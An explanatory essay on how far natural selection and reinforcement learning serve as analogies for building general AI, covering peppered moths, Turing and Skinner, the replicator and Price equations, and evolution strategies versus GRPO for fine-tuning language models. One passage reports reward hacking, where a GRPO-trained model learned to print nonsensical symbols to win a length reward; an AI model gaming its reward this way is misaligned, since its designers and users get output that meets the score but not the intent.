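# Natural selection and reinforcement learning as guides to designing general AI, and the limits of the analogies

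## What is being compared when AI training is likened to evolution?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits spread through a population because the organisms that carry them leave more descendants. Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial, in which actions followed by more reward become more likely. Either process can produce skilled behaviour that nobody planned in detail. Natural selection also produced the human brain, so people who hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can learn and do roughly all the cognitive work people do, often look to evolution for guidance. Some hold that evolution trained the brain much as engineers train a neural network. Others hold that evolution produced a learning program, encoded in the genome, and that training starts at birth. The first view leads to building AGI through a vast automated search,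 and the second leads to writing a learning program by hand.

### Selection among moths

The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). None of the principles refers to genes, and Lewontin thought they predicted change at every level of biological organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes attempts to apply the theory to the immune system, the spread of ideas and even quantum physics, along with doubts about how far it can be extended.

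Peppered moths show the principles at work on a single gene. The moths are pale or dark, and one copy of the dark version of the gene is enough to make a moth dark. Dark moths became common in Britain when soot blackened the bark on which they rest by day, and they have become rare again since 1970. Biologists argued for years over whether birds were responsible. To try to settle this, Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths over six years in a Cambridgeshire garden. After his death, Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) analysed his records in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*. Majerus had let the moths settle on branches overnight and counted any missing four hours after sunrise as eaten. (He saw birds take about a quarter of these.) By that count, birds ate 963 of 4,522 pale moths (21%) and 100 of 342 dark ones (29%). After allowing for differences between years, Cook and colleagues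 estimated that a dark moth was about 91% as likely as a pale one to survive a day. The moths live for several days, so the disadvantage accumulates. Between 2001 and 2007, the dark share of moths caught nearby fell from 12% to 1%.

The pale moths had higher fitness, meaning a greater tendency to leave descendants. Biologists often need a wider notion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives' offspring. The moth population in the garden changed because birds removed some moths faster than others. No individual moth learned anything or changed colour. A mutation created the dark form, and selection then made it common or rare.

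### Reward in a maze

RL usually changes a single learner, called the agent. For example, a program that plays Pac-Man receives the pixels on the screen at each moment and chooses an action, such as turning left. The rule it uses to choose is its policy. A reward function assigns a number to what happens to the agent, such as ten points for eating a pellet and minus a hundred for running into a ghost, and the agent learns by adjusting its policy to raise the total.

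Suppose that at one junction the policy goes left or right equally often, and that a ghost usually waits on the left. After some games, right turns have preceded higher totals, so the learning algorithm shifts the policy to go right 60% of the time, and later 90%. No one specified the correct turn, so the program had to try both. In a neural network, the shift consists of small changes to the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates the direction in which changing each weight would improve the result.

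Reward often comes long after the actions that earned it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this delay in language model training in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). The model gets a problem and takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that score becomes the training signal for every step. The model learns nothing until the solution is complete. One remedy is a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the end, much as a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong without finishing the game.

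Language models go through pretraining before RL. In pretraining, which uses more data than any other stage, the model learns to predict text. Pretraining also works by gradient descent, but the signal comes from the next word in a document rather than from a reward for acting.

### Loops inside loops

Training a program to play Pac-Man involves two algorithms, one that plays the game and one that edits the first. Steven Byrnes, who writes on AI safety and the brain, begins *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* with this observation and points out that evolution has the same two-layer structure, since natural selection edits the brain through the genome. The editing process, a slow search, is called the outer loop, and the faster process that it shapes and that runs inside it is called the inner loop.

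The comparison is complicated because animals and machines both have more than two layers. In animals, natural selection shapes the brain over many generations, the brain learns from experience within a lifetime, and the knowledge and habits it acquires guide behavior from one second to the next. Lifetime learning is therefore an inner loop relative to evolution and an outer loop relative to habits. In machines, engineers revise code, the code runs a training process, and the process produces a model that may itself do in-context learning, which means picking up a task from its input while its weights stay fixed. People who liken AI to evolution disagree about which machine layer corresponds to which animal layer.

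| In animals | Evolution as training | Genome as code | Pretraining as evolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural selection | The training run | Engineers writing and revising code | Pretraining on text |
| The genome | No separate counterpart; training edits the weights directly | The source code | No separate counterpart; the results sit in the weights |
| Within-lifetime learning | Learning that the finished model does as it runs | The training run | RL after pretraining |
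| An adult's thought and behaviour | The model's output | The trained agent at work | The model's output after RL |
| An instinct | Something the training run put there | A behaviour or reward that engineers wrote in | An ability present before RL begins |
| Design it suggests | Run a large search and let it do the designing | Write a learning algorithm and a reward function | Imitate human text first, then apply RL |

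Byrnes carefully defines "evolution as training" because he wants to reject it. In his definition, engineers run an automated search that finds an inner algorithm. The search does the real design work, so the inner algorithm might include, for instance, an RL system that the engineers don't know about. The AGI is the inner algorithm alone, which can answer a question with the outer search switched off, just as a person can answer one without any further evolution. Projects that use a search only to choose the number of layers or the learning rate don't count, because people still designed the algorithm.

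He prefers the "genome as code" analogy because he expects people to design general learning algorithms themselves. In this analogy, the files that train the Pac-Man agent correspond to the genome, the training corresponds to a life, and engineers take the place of evolution.

The comparison of pretraining to evolution comes from people who work with language models. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that pretraining is a "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which RL can work. Patel replied that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge more than the knowledge itself. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested to Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026) that pretraining and RL instead both lie somewhere between human evolution and human learning, since a language model starts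 from random weights while a brain starts with its regions already connected to inputs and outputs. Sutskever thought pretraining was an attempt to do the work of both evolution and childhood, and doubted that it has any human counterpart.

The meaning of a fact about AI training depends on what the training is compared to. Language models read trillions of words in pretraining, as Amodei noted, far more than any child hears. That figure points to a serious defect in the learning algorithm if pretraining corresponds to a childhood, but it is hardly surprising if pretraining corresponds to hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Switching comparisons partway through an argument can make the same figure support almost anything.

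### Turing's child and Skinner's pigeonholes

The comparison dates back to the beginning of AI research. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers might take fifty years to write an adult mind by hand, if they threw nothing away. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind instead and then educating it. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing likened the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

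This is the "genome as code" comparison, though Turing didn't call it that. He gave two reasons to expect the experimenter to be faster than evolution. Survival is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure it faster. The experimenter can also trace a weakness to its cause and think of a change likely to fix it, whereas evolution relies on random mutation.

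The education Turing described was close to modern RL. A punishment signal would make the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal would make the events just before it more likely to. He tried this on one simple machine and did not consider the experiment a success. He also pointed out that a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so the pupil needs other channels, such as language, for most of what it learns. Sutskever made a related complaint 75 years later, that RL on language models yields relatively little learning from each very long attempt at a problem.

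Turing's plan depended on his hope that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that a programmer could write something like it without much labour. If evolution supplies a lot of mechanism, in instincts or in the reward system, then programmers have to write much more than Turing hoped, or find another way to get that mechanism.

In *Selection by consequences* (1981, reprinted 1984), the psychologist B. F. Skinner classed natural selection and operant conditioning as two kinds of one causal process. Operant conditioning is the process in animal behaviour by which a response grows stronger when certain events follow it. The consequence that matters is reproduction in natural selection and reinforcement, the psychologist's counterpart of reward, in operant conditioning. Skinner added a third kind for cultures, which evolve through their effects on the group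 that practises them.

Skinner also explained why the second kind arose. Behaviour shaped by natural selection works well only in conditions like those in which it evolved. An animal that can learn new behaviour copes with a wider range of conditions, and a species that learns quickly needs less innate behaviour. Conditioning could therefore replace instincts as well as add to them.

His account makes two claims that are easy to confuse. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, an essay in the same tradition, distinguishes the claim that evolution explains why animals can learn from the claim that explanations of learned behaviour have the same form as explanations of evolved traits. The first claim could be true even if learning worked nothing like selection, because a process can produce something that works differently from itself.

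The dispute is over the claim about form. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) supports Skinner's view and goes further, recasting RL as replication, variation and selection among patterns within one brain. *The non-Darwinian evolution of behavers and behaviors* (2018) proposes that processes other than Darwinian selection may better model some of the competition among an animal's responses. One such process is random drift, in which types become common or rare by chance. Even if Skinner's classification is right, it is of little use for design, because two processes of the same kind can differ greatly in speed and in what they can build.

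### What an analogy can be good for

People put these comparisons to three uses, and each needs a different amount of support.

The least demanding use of the analogy is as a source of ideas. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, look to developmental biology for ways to build networks that can learn new things without losing what they learned before. They note that one can regard gradient descent as selection from a stock of random initial weights that is never replenished. The accuracy of that description hardly matters if the designs it prompts work. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) reports a system inspired by the Baldwin effect, in which learning can steer genetic evolution even though what is learned is not inherited. Offspring in this system did inherit weights that learning had changed, so the experiment could not show a Baldwin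 effect, and the paper keeps the biological analogy "only as a hypothesis" for further tests.

An analogy can also prove that something is possible. Human brains exist, so matter can support general intelligence, and natural selection produced them, so a process without foresight can find general intelligence. This argument is solid, but it doesn't establish how many resources such a process needs or that engineers should take the same route. Birds proved that heavy bodies can fly, and the Wright brothers took ideas from them but, as Byrnes remarks, did not use an evolutionary process to design their aircraft.

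The most ambitious use of the analogy treats evolution as evidence of what will happen. The reasoning is that if evolution had some property, AI training will have it too, because the two are similar. This only works if the property comes from a mechanism that both processes share. For example, the age of the Earth does not show that machine intelligence must take a very long time to develop. Evolution is slow largely for the reasons Turing gave, that advantages are measured by survival and improvements have to wait for random mutations, and an engineer does not have to work under either constraint.

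Skinner's point about changed conditions holds up better. Dark wings that hid a moth on sooty bark exposed it on clean bark. A Pac-Man policy that has learned to turn right will do badly if someone moves the ghost. Both fail because their traits were shaped by past consequences, not present conditions. So it is reasonable to expect trained agents, like evolved animals, to go wrong when their surroundings change. But we can't infer from the shared mechanism how large a change it takes. Amodei recalled that early language models generalised poorly after training on a narrow range of text and much better once the training text came from all over the internet.

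## Are natural selection and reinforcement learning mathematically the same process?

They are the same in one simple case. When a learner repeatedly faces the same choice and follows a rule the economist John Cross proposed in 1973, its habits change on average exactly as a population does in the textbook equation for natural selection. But most RL algorithms follow other rules, and real populations don't quite follow the textbook equation. The resulting differences range from small to enormous.

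### One equation for moths and habits

Suppose a population contains several types, with xᵢ the share of type i, fᵢ its fitness and f̄ the average fitness. The replicator equation gives the rate at which the share changes:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A type that does better than average spreads in proportion to its advantage, and a type that does worse shrinks. The share xᵢ appears on the right side of the equation because a rare type has few members to reproduce. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes the equation as linking the payoffs in a game to the spread of strategies through a large, well-mixed population.

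Now take a single learner that chooses action i with probability xᵢ and receives a reward rᵢ between 0 and 1. Under Cross's rule, the learner moves the probability of the action it has just taken towards 1, covering a fraction s·rᵢ of the remaining distance, where s is a small step size. It cuts the probability of every other action by the same fraction, so the total stays at 1. In any round, one of two things happens to xᵢ:

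- With probability xᵢ, the learner takes action i, and xᵢ rises by s·rᵢ(1 − xᵢ).
- With probability xⱼ, the learner takes some other action j, and xᵢ falls by s·rⱼ·xᵢ.

Weighting each change by its probability and adding them up gives an expected change of s·xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward. This is the replicator equation with reward in place of fitness. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997), Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed that as the steps get smaller, the learner's actual path also approaches the replicator path over any fixed period. The learner never calculates the average reward. The r̄ term appears because the probabilities have to sum to 1, just as the shares of pale and dark moths do.

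### Why policy gradient is slow to revive a neglected action

A neural-network agent usually gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Policy gradient methods, a large family of RL algorithms, adjust the scores in the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

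*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares the replicator equation with softmax policy gradient. An action's advantage is its reward minus the average reward. The replicator equation amounts to raising each action's score at a rate equal to its advantage, while softmax policy gradient multiplies that rate by the action's current probability. Under softmax policy gradient, the score of an action the agent seldom takes therefore rises slowly, even when that action is much the best.

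For example, suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0.5, and the agent takes A with probability 0.1 and B with 0.9. The average reward is 0.55, so A's advantage is 0.45 and B's is −0.05. Under the replicator equation, A's probability grows at 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 per unit of time. Under softmax policy gradient, A's score rises at 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 and B's score falls at 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the gap between them widens at 0.09. A's probability then grows at 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.0081, less than a fifth of the rate under the replicator equation.

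With two actions, policy gradient changes p, the probability of the better action, at 2p(1 − p) times the rate of the replicator equation. That makes it half as fast at p = 0.5 and about 500 times slower at p = 0.001. With the same rewards, p rises from 0.001 to 0.5 in 14 units of time under the replicator equation and in about 1,000 under policy gradient. A bigger step size doesn't solve the problem, because a step big enough to offset the slowdown at p = 0.001 would be far too big at p = 0.5.

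Hennes and colleagues showed the drawback of policy gradient's extra factor in a game of matching pennies. The agent wins a round by matching its opponent, who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They measured regret, which is how much less the agent earns than it would have earned by sticking to the best single action. With policy gradient, regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third action that always loses, regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds. Regret stayed constant with Hedge, an algorithm that applies the replicator equation in discrete steps. The researchers then removed the extra factor from policy gradient with a one-line change, and the new agents adapted faster than the old ones in two simplified forms of poker and in the card game Goofspiel.

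An agent whose surroundings may change, such as a Pac-Man player whose ghosts sometimes move, does better with the replicator form of the update, so here the evolutionary equation supports a specific design choice.

### What the Price equation covers

Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, argues that selection and nearly all learning algorithms have a common structure underneath such differences. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970. Let z be any measurable trait, and let w be an individual's fitness divided by the average. The change in the average trait is then

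Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

The covariance term is the change that occurs because individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The expectation term is the change in the trait itself, within individuals or between parents and offspring. In Majerus's garden, 342 of the 4,864 moths (7.0%) were dark. After the birds had fed, 242 of the 3,801 survivors (6.4%) were dark. No moth changed colour, so the expectation term is zero and the covariance term equals the whole fall.

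A single agent that adjusts its own weights is the opposite case. A population of one has no covariance, so all the change falls in the expectation term. To bring the two together, Frank rewrites the covariance term. Draw the straight line that best predicts fitness from the trait, and the covariance equals the slope of that line times the variance of the trait. In other words, a population moves by its spread multiplied by the slope of fitness. Frank then points out that many algorithms for improving a single set of numbers also multiply a slope by something that sets the scale. In plain gradient descent that something is a constant, and in Newton's method it is the inverse of the local curvature. Adding a term for bias, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and a term for noise gives his general law:

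Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is the traits or weights, f is the slope (force), M is the scaling (metric), b is the bias and ξ is the noise. Frank fits Bayesian updating, stochastic gradient descent and Adam (a widely used optimiser for training neural networks) into this form.

He also writes that the law "is not an empirical hypothesis", which limits its use. The Price equation holds for every population that changes, even by luck alone, because w measures who left descendants, not why. The general law also holds for both learners in the example above. The slope is the difference in reward, 0.5, for both, but M is p(1 − p) for the replicator equation and 2p²(1 − p)² for policy gradient. The law alone can't be used to predict that policy gradient is 500 times slower when p is small, because that difference depends entirely on M.

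The two processes also differ in where M comes from. An engineer can choose it, but in a population it is the genetic variation that happens to exist. If none exists in some direction, the population can't move that way, however strongly selection favours it. To predict a population two generations ahead, a biologist also needs to know how its variation will have changed after one, which the Price equation doesn't supply. Frank's law is useful for comparing algorithms, but it gives no reason to expect that a property of evolution will appear in RL.

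### Estimating a gradient by mutation

Evolution strategies (ES) are the methods that come closest to selection among those that people use to train large networks. The engineer starts with a network's weights θ and makes many copies, adding random noise σε to the weights of each, where ε is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 and σ sets the size of the mutations. Each copy then attempts the task and gets a score f. The update moves θ towards the noise in the copies that scored well and away from the noise in the others, according to the estimate

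(1/σ)E[f(θ + σε)ε]

This works because, close to θ, the score of a mutated copy is roughly f(θ) + σ(g·ε), where g is the gradient. Multiplying this by ε/σ gives two terms. The term containing f(θ) averages to zero, since the noise is as often negative as positive. The other term, (g·ε)ε, averages to g. The engineer can therefore estimate the gradient from the scores without differentiating anything. The method works even when the score jumps abruptly as the weights change, because averaging over many copies smooths the jumps.

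Biologists have a close counterpart in Russell Lande's 1970s work on traits that follow a bell curve in the population, which *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points to. For such traits, the average slope of fitness equals the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness. In effect, the population climbs a version of the fitness landscape blurred to the width of its own spread. But a real population inherits its spread from the previous generation, whereas standard ES discards all its copies after each round and scatters new ones around a single centre.

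ES gives noisy gradient estimates because each copy tests only one random direction, and a network has as many independent directions as it has weights. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) gives the exact size of the error when the score is locally linear in the weights and the engineer tests each direction both forwards and backwards. With d weights and N directions, the expected squared error is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 17 million weights, testing 30 directions gives an error about 750 times as long as the gradient. Curvature adds further noise, which also grows with the number of weights, according to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026). Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that the mutations have to shrink faster than 1/√d for the ES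 update to approach the true gradient in general.

But nearly all of that error points in irrelevant directions. The same straight-line assumption implies that the typical error along the gradient is √(2/N) of the gradient's length, whatever the number of weights. For N = 30 directions, that is about 26%. Each update therefore combines a reasonably accurate step in the useful direction with a vastly larger random step in all the others. Whether ES works depends on how much harm the random step does.

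### Evolution strategies against RL in language models

For years, researchers assumed that the harm would be prohibitive in a network with billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* by fine-tuning seven language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using only 30 mutated copies per round. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For instance, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 by writing 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared ES with two standard RL methods, PPO and GRPO. PPO uses a learned value function, while GRPO samples several answers to the same question and makes the above-average ones more likely.

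Evolution strategies (ES) achieved higher accuracy than the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO on all seven models. With the same number of training examples evaluated, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. On the smallest model, ES reached 14.4% accuracy, while neither reinforcement learning method exceeded 0.5%.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the same ES code with a different implementation of GRPO. They tested two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were three or four points, but GRPO led by 22 points on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B.

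| Model | Study | ES on Countdown (%) | GRPO on Countdown (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| RWKV-7 1.5B | Sarkar and colleagues | 35 | 23 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hoy and colleagues | 78.6 | 74.5 |

The two studies that share models disagree much more about GRPO than about ES. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the GRPO score nearly quadruples from one study to the other. The likeliest explanation is that the first study's RL baseline was weak, even though Qiu and colleagues searched for good settings separately for each model. (They used one fixed group of settings for ES, which does suggest that ES needs less tuning.)

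Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, a more efficient form of ES that builds each mutation from a pair of thin matrices so that a graphics chip can test many copies at once. They compared it with GRPO using the same hardware and running time. On RWKV-7, a recurrent language model, EGGROLL could run 1,024 attempts in parallel on one chip, while GRPO could run only 64 because it needs memory for its gradients. EGGROLL also beat GRPO with a 7-billion-weight model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With a 14-billion-weight model, EGGROLL raised accuracy on the AIME competition problems from 13% to 30% for 2024 and from 7% to 33% for 2025. GRPO didn't fit in memory at that size, so there is no RL score to compare. Kaya and Hashemi have since improved on EGGROLL by testing each mutation only once. In the same running time, their version raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to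 79%, but they didn't include an RL run for comparison.

ES also changes the model's weights differently from GRPO. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks and found that a long ES run beat GRPO on every task when they trained on each one separately. When they trained on the tasks in sequence, with shorter ES runs, ES moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did, in a nearly unrelated direction, but models halfway between the two solutions worked about as well as either. This is consistent with ES making a small useful change within a much larger random one. The random part lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while accuracy rose slightly under GRPO. ES did better than GRPO on a test of following instructions. Abdi and colleagues found that a model learning Countdown lost about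 10% of its best score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and that the losses continued long after it had stopped improving at Countdown.

In favour of ES, Qiu and colleagues reported less reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. They rewarded a model for matching the length of the shortest correct answer. GRPO sometimes learned to print a few nonsensical symbols unless they added a penalty for straying from the original model, but ES never did. They suggest that this is because ES optimises the average reward of many models with similar weights, so a trick that works only at one precise setting of the weights scores badly. This explanation is plausible, but they tested it on only one simple reward.

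Together, the experiments show that a method much like selection can compete with RL at fine-tuning models of modest size, but not that it is better. They also all began with a pretrained model, which gradient descent had already made competent.

### Credit and gradients

When a bird eats a moth, selection acts on the whole animal and doesn't separate the moth's fine colour from its poor choice of branch. RL with a value function can, in principle, distinguish the good actions in an attempt from the bad ones. Evolution strategies (ES) are like selection here, since each mutated copy gets one score for everything it did.

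In practice, RL on language models often gives up this advantage. GRPO, for instance, gives every word in an answer the same credit. Qiu and colleagues argue that this makes RL noisier than ES on long tasks, because RL adds randomness at every word, whereas ES adds it once, to the weights, and the model then answers without further randomness. They cite a theoretical analysis in which the amount of exploration needed grows with the square of the number of weights when exploring by changing weights, and with the fourth power of the task's length when exploring by trying actions. By that analysis, ES should do better relative to RL as tasks get longer and worse as models get bigger, unless only a few directions in the weights matter.

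Even when the reward only roughly indicates which words helped, a reinforcement learning algorithm can use a gradient. It can calculate how a change in each of the agent's weights would have altered the probability of the words the agent chose. Natural selection has no such gradient and relies on random mutations.

The gap is widest when training starts from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain a small language model that works entirely in whole numbers, for which ordinary gradients aren't available. With 1,048,576 mutated copies per round, it predicted text slightly better than a similar-sized transformer they trained by plain gradient descent on the same amount of data per step (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better). Training it took about 180 times as much computing time. Engineers should normally use a gradient if they can calculate one, and use ES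 when the gradient doesn't exist, takes too much memory or is too noisy.

### Rivals and bad years

Fitness in the replicator equation is relative, and it can depend on what others in the population do. Consider a game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If everyone cooperates, everyone earns 2. But a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator in the same population, so defectors spread and the average payoff falls to 0, which leaves everyone worse off than when all cooperated. An RL agent in a fixed environment never faces this problem, because its actions compete only with one another and a better policy earns more.

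Several RL agents learning together do face it, but they can escape it in ways that the basic equation doesn't describe. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied pairs of learners that play this game repeatedly and remember the previous round. Cooperation can hold if both learn to repeat a move that went well and switch after one that went badly. With these payoffs, it is stable for both to play this way when they value a reward in the next round at more than half of the same reward now. The replicator equation has no term for how much agents value future rewards. Selection among strategies with memory can also sustain cooperation, so memory is part of the explanation, but the two processes don't favour all the same strategies. Tit-for-tat, a strategy famous from studies of how cooperation evolves, copies the other player's last move, and it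 isn't stable among these learners. An agent facing it does better by always cooperating if it values the future enough, or by always defecting if it doesn't.

Natural selection and RL can also favour different behaviour when conditions vary from year to year. Consider an annual plant whose seeds each produce four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, with good and bad years equally likely. A type whose seeds all sprout at once has the highest average output, two seeds per seed per year, but the first bad year wipes it out. A type that keeps half its seeds dormant multiplies by 2.5 in a good year and by 0.5 in a bad one, so it grows by a quarter over one good year and one bad year. Growth multiplies across generations, so selection favours the type with dormant seeds. An RL agent that maximises its average reward per year would choose to sprout every seed. A designer who wanted the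 agent to keep some seeds dormant would have to reward the logarithm of growth or make extinction part of the task.

### Luck

The replicator equation describes infinitely large populations. Finite populations also undergo random drift, called genetic drift when it acts on genes, which can eliminate a fitter type before selection has had time to make it more common.

Something similar happens under Cross's rule, though the averages don't show it. The learner described earlier starts with a 0.1 probability of taking the better action. Each time it takes the worse action, it still collects a reward of 0.5, so that action becomes more likely. With a step size of 0.2, the better action's probability shrinks by a tenth each time this happens. Multiplying the probabilities of taking the worse action every time gives a 36% chance that the learner never tries the better one, however long it goes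 on. With a step size of 0.02, the chance is about 1 in 29,000. Smaller steps make the learner less likely to lose the better action by chance, much as a larger population makes a rare gene less likely to disappear by chance.

In RL with many agents, the number of experiences that an agent averages over before each update has a similar effect. Geng and colleagues found that the random part of the learning shrinks with the square root of this number, and they treat this randomness as a counterpart of chance in finite populations. It sometimes helped. In a game where both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable, agents that started by defecting switched to cooperation sooner when they averaged over fewer experiences.

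The wandering of weights in the ES experiments also looks like genetic drift. When a weight has no effect on the task, its changes are random, and Hoy and colleagues found that the squared distance travelled grows with the number of rounds and shrinks as the number of copies rises. Traits that don't affect fitness drift apart in much the same way, and faster in small populations. An engineer using ES can therefore protect a model's other skills in the same ways a conservationist limits genetic drift, with a larger population or fewer generations.

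### Bits per generation

In his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay estimated how fast selection can put information into a genome. In his model, each genome has G bits, fitness is the number of bits in the right state, and only the fitter half of the population survives each generation.

Without sex, each child is a mutated copy of one parent. Most mutations to a well-adapted genome do harm, so a lineage can tolerate only about one per child, and fitness rises by about one bit per generation at best. With sex, each child takes every bit from one parent or the other. The number of correct bits then varies between siblings by roughly √G, where G is the number of bits in the genome. This gives selection much more variation to act on, and improvements that arose in separate families can end up in the same genome. Fitness can then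 rise by around √G bits per generation, which is about 10,000 bits for a genome of 100 million bits. The calculation assumes that every bit contributes to fitness independently, but real genes interact, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale.

An RL agent graded only pass or fail gets at most one bit of information per attempt, and about half a bit if it succeeds one time in ten. By this measure, RL isn't obviously richer in information than selection. Its advantages are that an attempt can take seconds, while a generation takes months or years, and that the gradient spreads the little the agent learns across all its weights. Evolution strategies resemble sexual reproduction more than cloning, because each update mixes contributions from every copy in the population. A search that kept only the best mutant each round would discard most of that information.

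### Does adaptation maximise anything?

All these comparisons treat adaptation as a process of increasing fitness or reward. Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon reject this in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, although they think that something like selection happens inside brains. They follow the economist Herbert Simon, who held that organisms adapt well enough to get by but don't generally optimise. In their account, two processes drive evolution. One improves fitness within a way of life, while the other produces new ways of life as organisms escape competition by moving into empty niches and changing their surroundings. An organism only has to be viable to persist, and nothing rewards it for approaching a final best design.

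They make the argument precise with a theorem about when a single reward number can represent a set of goals. The theorem requires that any two outcomes be comparable, but Hamidi and Deacon think there is no fact about whether grass or a grasshopper is the better solution. It also requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option, which can fail when an animal must keep its risk within a limit. Suppose an open field yields 10 units of food a day at a 10% risk of death, a thicket yields 2 units at no risk, and the animal must keep its average risk to 5%. Its best plan is to spend half its days in the field and half in the thicket, for an average of 6 units a day. No combination of a fixed reward for food and a fixed penalty for risk makes this plan score higher than both always using the field and always using the thicket. With a low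 penalty, always using the field scores highest, with a high penalty, always using the thicket does, and at the one value in between, all the plans tie.

The point about grass and grasshoppers counts against the claim that evolution as a whole maximises a score, but not against the replicator equation, which only compares types competing in the same population. The foraging argument is easier to dispute. Death matters to selection because it ends reproduction, so a biologist can measure both food and danger by their effect on the number of offspring. An animal that forages when hungry and hides when full will also appear to mix the two behaviours, while following a fixed rule that a single reward can represent. Hamidi and Deacon accept that the standard framework can represent priorities that vary with circumstances, so their case depends on there being a limit that no amount of food can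 justify exceeding.

Their distinction between the two engines matters more for design. Policy gradient, Cross's rule and standard ES all tend towards one solution, so they won't reproduce the variety that evolution did. An engineer who wants variety has to build it in. Quality-diversity algorithms do this by sorting candidates into niches by behaviour and keeping the best in each, so a slow but unusual walking robot can survive even if robots in other niches are faster.

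## How do instincts differ from learned behaviour, and when does selection favour each?

An instinct is behaviour that develops reliably without the animal having to learn it from experience. Selection favours instinct when the best action stays the same from one generation to the next. It favours learning when the best action changes between generations but stays the same within a lifetime, provided the animal lives long enough for the benefit of learning to outweigh what it loses while learning. If its life is too short for that, selection favours a fixed action, even though the best action varies between generations. Most behaviour combines instinct and learning, because animals learn using inherited rewards, expectations and movements.

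### Meanings of "innate"

Researchers have used "innate" to mean present at birth, typical of the species, not learned, or hard to change by rearing the animal differently. *Innateness and the sciences* (Mameli and Bateson, 2006) reviews 26 possible definitions and finds problems with all of them. For example, defining innate traits as those influenced by genes includes every trait, while defining them as those determined by genes excludes every trait, because none develops from genes alone. Eight of the definitions pick out something scientifically useful, but the same trait can be innate under one of those eight and not under another.

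Ospreys, for example, catch live fish with their talons. The skill is typical of the species, but each bird needs long practice to acquire it. Mameli and Bateson imagine a mutation that made some ospreys inclined to learn to fish. If those birds left more offspring, the mutation would spread, and fishing would be an adaptation that every osprey still had to learn. For this reason, *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* calls it "highly unreliable" to infer that a trait is unlearned because it is an adaptation.

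Mallard ducklings recognise their species' maternal call as soon as they hatch, but they recognise it better if they have heard their own calls inside the egg. Their own calls sound quite different from the mother's, so the ducklings are not memorising her call in advance.

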